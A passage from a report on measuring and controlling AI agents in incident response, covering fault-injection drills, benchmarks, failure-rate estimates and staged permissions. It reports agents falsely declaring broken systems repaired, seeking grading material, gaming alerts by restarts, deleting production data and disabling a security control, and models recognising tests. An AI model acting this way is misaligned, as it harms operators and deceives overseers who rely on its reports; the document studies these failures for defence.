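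All three measures warn of little besides harmful repairs. For example, a read-only copilot that slowly erodes engineers' skills has a reversal rate of zero because it makes no changes to reverse. No one has shown that agents with high reversal rates go on to cause more severe failures, so a rise is only a reason to investigate or withdraw permissions.

### A set that covers the whole range

Together, a handful of measures can cover ordinary incidents, the tail and early warning, though no single one does. The data requirements below are for the running example and assume an 80% chance of detecting the stated change unless the table says otherwise.

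| Covers | Measure | Data needed | Would it reveal a tail shift? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary incidents | Geometric mean duration, with the number of incidents | 52 incidents per period for a halving | No | Established statistic, less common in operations |
| Ordinary incidents and the tail | Total full-outage minutes, with the largest incident shown separately | Over a century for a 10% error, if severe failures come once a decade | Yes, once a severe failure happens | Established for electricity and telecoms |
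| The tail | Number of incidents over four hours | 1.6 years per period for a halving | Only if familiar kinds of incident get longer or more frequent | Established method; the threshold is a choice |
| The tail | Number of severe failures, with service-years observed | 28 service-years without one to exclude the break-even rate with 95% confidence | Yes, but slowly | Established method |
| Early warning | Reversal rate of the agent's changes, with the harm they caused | About 750 changes per period for a doubling from 3% | It could warn of harmful repairs | Suggested |
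| Early warning | Time to regain control, typical and longest | About 33 takeovers per period for a doubling | It could warn of harmful repairs | Suggested |
| Early warning | A few near misses, read closely | One is enough to learn from; no number gives a rate | It could uncover a new kind of failure | Established in aviation, new in software |

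## Testing rare failures with drills and injected faults

Instead of waiting decades for severe failures, a team can cause them on purpose in a copy of its system that has no real users. This is called fault injection. Within weeks, the team can see how an AI agent and the people around it behave in an emergency that might happen once in ten years on the live service, though these tests can't be used to estimate how often such emergencies will occur.

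### Running a trial

The trial starts with a catalogue of faults that caused severe failures or nearly did. Few teams have many examples of their own, so public reports help. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) collects 950 reports from Microsoft Azure, Google, GitHub and Atlassian, of which 911 include the cause and 832 include the steps that ended the incident. The catalogue should also cover accidents caused by AI agents. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a case at the company PocketOS, where an agent working on a test environment reportedly deleted the production database and its backups.

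Next, the team reproduces each fault in the test copy. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) advises injecting defects rather than symptoms. If a testing tool keeps killing a program, the only fix is to switch off the tool, and responders learn nothing about repair. One of its scenarios sets a 50-millisecond timeout and 30 retries, sends 3,000 requests a second, and then briefly overloads the processor. The resulting retry storm continues after the overload ends, so responders have to find the bad settings.

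The copy also needs problems unrelated to the failure being tested. Datadog tests its investigation agent by replaying past incidents. Datadog's Benjamin Barton reports in *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents* that the first replays contained little beyond the evidence for the true cause, which made the agent look better than it was. Adding unrelated services and errors cut its pass rate by roughly 11%.

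A single run then goes like this, combining the procedure of Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, with that of Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*:

1. Build a fresh copy, start simulated traffic, and check that everything is healthy and no earlier fault remains.
2. Inject the fault and confirm that requests are failing.
3. Hand the incident to the responders, with a fixed time limit and the permissions they would have in real work.
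4. When they declare it over, keep the traffic running, restart the repaired service or trigger the fault again, and see whether the repair holds.
5. Compare the data and settings with the healthy copy to find anything the responders damaged.

Before using a scenario, the team should do two more runs. The run with a known good repair must pass, and the run where nobody acts must fail.

Each fault goes to responders without AI, responders with AI, and AI alone, in random order. An AI agent can repeat a fault with no memory of earlier attempts, but an engineer who has solved a fault will solve it faster next time, so each engineer should see a given fault only once. The human trials therefore take a lot of engineers' time. Fifty trials of each of three fault types, both with and without AI, come to 300 sessions, or ten one-hour sessions for each of 30 engineers.

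Each trial needs three scores, one of which is time to contain, measured from the first failed request until requests succeed and keep succeeding. A trial that runs out of time before containment is recorded as "at least 60 minutes" because, as with an incident that is still open, only the minimum time is known.

Damage added needs a comparison with doing nothing. *From Outcomes to Components* (2026) divides the loss that a repair prevents by the loss that a reference repair prevents:

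recovery rate = (loss if nobody acts − loss after this repair) ÷ (loss if nobody acts − loss after the reference repair)

Suppose a fault would cause 200 full-outage minutes if nobody acted and 20 with the reference repair. An agent that limits the loss to 38 minutes saves 162 of the 180 minutes that the reference repair saves, so it scores 0.9. An agent that raises the loss to 260 minutes scores −0.33, and any negative score means the repair was worse than doing nothing. The team should report the worst trial as well as the average.

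To test the quality of the handover when the agent gives up, the team has an engineer who hasn't seen the incident take over with only the agent's notes, and records how long the engineer needs to regain control. A reviewer also checks whether the notes list every change the agent made and distinguish what it established from what it guessed.

Responders in a drill know that something is about to break, so their results look better than they would in a real incident. Models can sometimes recognise a test too, so good behaviour in a copy of the system is weaker evidence than the same behaviour in live work.

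### Public benchmarks

Researchers have built many standard tests for AI agents in operations. *ITBench* (Jha and colleagues, 2025) reported that agents resolved 11.4% of its reliability scenarios. A later version, Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), uses saved data to test only diagnosis, not repair. An agent that misses any true cause scores zero, and one that finds them all loses points for each component it wrongly blames. The best model scored 47% at launch in May 2026, and the top score on the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, is 56.2%.

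OpenRCA also tests only diagnosis. The agent gets half an hour of records from one of three companies' systems and must identify some combination of when the fault began, which component failed and why. An answer with any wrong element gets no credit. The best model in the original study solved 11.3% of the 335 cases. *EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reached 40.6% to 43.9% by having ordinary software pick out the abnormal readings before a language model processed them.

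These scores depend heavily on what the agent knows about the particular system. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) wrote diagnostic rules from failures in one deployment and tried them on a second, similar one. The share of fully correct answers on the second deployment rose from 14% to 36%. A company should therefore test an agent with the company's own runbooks, and not expect a public score to apply to its systems.

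AIOpsLab and SREGym let agents repair a running system. AIOpsLab passes a repair if every service is up afterwards. SREGym, by Clark and colleagues, also checks that the fault itself is gone. They added this check because a loop passed 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems by restarting programs until the alert cleared.

Two newer benchmarks check for side effects. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a repair survives a restart and whether the agent cleaned up after itself. Fu and colleagues fail any repair that breaks protected data, exceeds the agent's permitted scope or doesn't last. They also cite DBA-Bench, in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

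| Benchmark | Task | 2026 score | Do harmful repairs count against the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITBench-AA | Diagnose 59 saved incidents | 56% | It makes no repairs |
| OpenRCA | Diagnose 335 saved failures | 41–44% | It makes no repairs |
| AIOpsLab | 48 problems, from detection to repair | Up to 83% of repairs, on problems that SREGym took from AIOpsLab and ITBench | Only if a service is down afterwards |
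| SREGym | Diagnose and repair 90 live failures | 27–61% for both | Only if the system is still unhealthy |
| Qi and colleagues' benchmark | Choose a repair for 302 incidents | 37–60% valid, among the strongest models | A harmful choice and a useless one both fail |
| InfraBench | 12 infrastructure tasks | 78% of attempts perfect | Partly; reviewers list risky commands separately |
| DBA-Bench | 106 database faults | 18% repaired safely | Yes |
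| Incident-Arena | 20 live faults | 64% | Yes |

The scores come from different models and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the benchmarks by difficulty. SREGym's scores come from early-2026 models, while Incident-Arena's best score comes from GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model. *DiagDBench* (2026), an even newer benchmark, has 454 expert-annotated database problems, some based on companies' real diagnosis records, and finds that agents still have limitations.

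Even the strictest of these tests don't measure how much damage an agent causes, which a safety evaluation needs to include. In a pass-or-fail test, an agent that does nothing and an agent that wipes a database both score zero. A company's own trial should count the damage in full-outage minutes.

Vendors' tests tend to be narrower. In *How we built an AI SRE agent that investigates like a team*, Shan and Ratchford describe Datadog's benchmark, which scores the agent's conclusions about real incidents. They also say the product cuts time to resolution by up to 95%, but a benchmark of diagnoses can't show whether faster repairs are safe.

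### Where agents fail

Across the benchmarks, choosing the right repair remains difficult even after a correct diagnosis. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the strongest models named the faulty service at least 91% of the time. But even when methods had identified both the service and the type of fault, they chose an invalid repair in 39.5% to 62% of cases, for example restarting a service when the fault was in how it looked up addresses.

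Agents also stop too early or carry on too long. In 1,638 of Incident-Arena's 3,000 attempts, the agent carried out every step of the correct repair, but only 59% of those attempts passed. About half of the rest failed because the agent declared success before the service had recovered, often while a backlog or corrupted records remained. Most of the others failed a safety check, many because the agent kept adjusting settings it had already fixed.

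On tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the repair in 595 attempts and declared the repair complete in 549 of them. These agents often reported that a broken system was repaired, whereas Tane expects a stuck agent to call an engineer and Hochstein fears it will keep acting. Agents work alone in the benchmark, so it doesn't show how many would have called for help if they could.

InfraBench found the same weakness. Agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked again, 80.9% of those on whether the repair lasted and 38.9% of those on cleanup, though only two tasks tested cleanup. Reviewers flagged only 27 of 16,511 commands as openly dangerous, but they didn't review every command, so 27 is a minimum. Of those, 22 were attempts to find or read the grading material. The others included deleting live database copies and switching off a security control on seven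 machines to get around one faulty rule.

Unfamiliar faults are harder still. Claude Code, one of the agents that Clark and colleagues tested, diagnosed and repaired 61% of problems taken from older benchmarks but 28% of problems with new kinds of failure. Its score on the new kinds rose to 49% when they added distracting noise. The increase is probably due to chance, since both scores on the new kinds come from 39 attempts each.

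### Drills with the AI switched off

Every few months, a team can also repeat the trials with responders alone to find out whether engineers who rely on AI are losing the ability to work without it.

Airlines have used drills to prepare pilots for rare failures for decades. Kalache notes that a modern turbine engine shuts down in flight less than once in 100,000 hours, so an airline pilot may never experience it outside a simulator. American rules require captains to complete recurrent training or a proficiency check every six months, including emergencies such as an engine failure during take-off. Kalache cites the crash of TransAsia Airways Flight 235, which lost thrust in one engine shortly after take-off. The aircraft could have flown on the other engine, but the crew misidentified the problem and it crashed 117 seconds after the first warning.

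For software, Rootly and Uptime Labs have built a simulated outage at an online shop. The engineer acts as incident commander while language models play the chief executive and customer support. Kalache says it feels real, but he doesn't report measuring whether it improves how engineers handle outages. The human score on DBA-Bench does measure repair skill, but it is a single measurement, so it can't show whether that skill is rising or falling.

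A team would have to collect that evidence itself. It should run the first round before adopting AI and use faults of matched difficulty in later rounds. Drill times vary less than those of real incidents because the team chooses the fault. If their standard deviation is 0.6 on the log scale, the earlier formula for ordinary incidents implies that the team needs about 82 drills per period for an 80% chance of detecting a 30% slowdown. Twenty engineers each doing two drills every six months would complete 80 in a year.

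Drills also give engineers practice, so a team that runs them often may find no loss of skill because the drills prevented it. That finding is weak evidence about engineers elsewhere who never practise.

### From trial results to a yearly rate

To estimate how often severe failures will happen, the team combines the trial results with its records. For each type of fault, f is the number of times a year it occurs and p is the chance that the response fails to stop it before it becomes severe:

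severe failures a year = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + fₙpₙ

Suppose ten years of records for the service in the running example include eight faults that could have reached every user. The faults fall into three types, and the team runs 50 trials of each type with AI and 50 without. A response fails if the fault would have caused at least 720 full-outage minutes. All the numbers are invented, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

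| Fault type | Times in 10 years | Faults a year | Failed responses, people alone | Failed responses, people with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad configuration reaches every server | 5 | 0.5 (0.16 to 1.17) | 6 of 50 (12%) | 2 of 50, or 4% (0.5% to 14%) |
| Main database loses data | 2 | 0.2 (0.02 to 0.72) | 7 of 50 (14%) | 5 of 50, or 10% (3% to 22%) |
| Retry storm outlasts its cause | 1 | 0.1 (0.003 to 0.56) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 50, or 30% (18% to 45%) |

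People alone: 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.098 a year

With AI: 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.070 a year

AI assistance therefore seems to reduce severe failures from one every 10 years to one every 14, even though it makes retry storms more dangerous. Before the trials, the rate with AI could have been anything from 0 to 0.8 a year. If the team knew the frequencies exactly, 50 trials of each type would narrow that range to roughly 0.04 to 0.10.

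But the team doesn't know the frequencies. It has seen one retry storm in ten years, which is compatible with a frequency as high as 0.56 a year, or about one every two years. At that frequency, there would be 0.21 severe failures a year with AI and 0.14 without it, so AI would make them more common. The two rates are equal when retry storms happen 0.24 times a year, or about once in four years, and the team can't learn from the test copy whether the true frequency is above or below that. Running 5,000 trials of each type instead of 50 would reduce the standard error of the rate with AI only from 0.040 to 0.034.

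Uncatalogued faults add to this rate. Alan Turing and I. J. Good's rule estimates how often new types will appear from the number of types seen exactly once. Only one type was seen exactly once in ten years, which gives about 0.1 new types a year, with a very wide margin of error. If the response failed on half of them, they would add 0.05 severe failures a year, nearly as much as the three known types together. Half is a guess, but Claude Code's results on SREGym's new failures suggest that agents do worse on unfamiliar faults.

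The catalogue must also include routine incidents, because an agent could turn one of them into a disaster. The service has 100 a year, so the chance of this has to stay below

0.106 ÷ 100 = 0.00106, or about 1 in 940

for the extra severe failures to stay under the break-even rate. Fifty clean trials show only that the chance is below about 6%, which would still allow six disasters a year. The team needs about 2,800 clean trials, the same number of incidents as in the 28 service-years that field data alone would take.

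A test copy can run 2,800 attempts in weeks. At the average model fees in Incident-Arena ($2.00 an attempt for Claude Opus 5.5 and $3.28 for GPT-6 Astra), they would cost $5,600 to $9,200, plus machines and engineers' time. The incidents would have to vary, because running the same 20 scenarios 140 times each would mostly show how the agent handles those 20.

### Letting results decide permissions

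A team can use these results to widen an agent's permissions in stages. The thresholds below are illustrative. Each team should set its own before the agent starts work, because a team that has already paid for a tool will be tempted to excuse a bad result.

| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | Limits that software enforces | What ends the stage early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only: investigate and propose repairs | Trials show that its searches leave the evidence intact | Read-only credentials; damaged databases examined only as copies | Searches that slow the live service |
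| Reversible actions: roll back a release, restart a service, add capacity | 300 reviewed proposals, none harmful; results at least as good as people alone on each catalogued fault | One service and 5% of users at a time; one failed repair, then a person takes over | Five reversals in the first 50 changes, or any attempt to get round a limit |
| Wider permissions: change settings across services, switch to a backup | About 2,800 clean trials of routine incidents; a year of reversible actions within the limits | No deleting data or backups; no changing its own permissions | Any severe failure that its actions contributed to |

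Given these invented results, the agent would fail the second stage's test on retry storms. The team could still let it handle the other two fault types and have it page an engineer whenever retries surge.

Read-only access isn't completely safe. On one InfraBench task, 13 of 18 agent setups damaged evidence just by opening a database before saving its log of recent changes, because opening it could trigger an automatic cleanup. This is why the table has agents examine copies.

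If none of 300 proposals is harmful, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the harmful share is below 1%. A service with 100 incidents a year would need three years to collect 300 proposals, so most have to come from the test copy.

The five-reversal rule would suspend an agent with a true reversal rate of 3% about 2% of the time. It would suspend an agent with a true rate of 10% in 57% of cases, and one with a rate of 15% in 89%. A stricter rule would suspend more bad agents, but also more good ones.

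Software has to enforce the limits, because instructions don't reliably restrain agents. Ji and colleagues gave coding agents 2,208 versions of routine operations requests, many of them vague about what to change or how far to go. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went too far in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. Signs that a mistake would affect shared or production systems barely made them more cautious. Asking a person to approve each step is only a partial remedy, since users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests, according to an Anthropic report cited by Ji and colleagues.

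Limiting how many users an agent's actions can affect may protect users more than any of the trials. If a mistake can affect only 5% of users, the outage would have to last ten days to equal 720 minutes of full outage. The team doesn't need to know which faults will occur or how the agent will respond to them, but the limit has to hold. A change to one service can still break a database that every service shares, so the team should test the limit by injecting a harmful action and measuring how far the damage spreads.

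A new model version should repeat the trials before it gets the old version's permissions. Barton's team reruns its full set of incidents every week because changes that improved one kind of investigation had made others worse unnoticed. One new reasoning strategy did well on a small subset, but the full set immediately revealed a regression.
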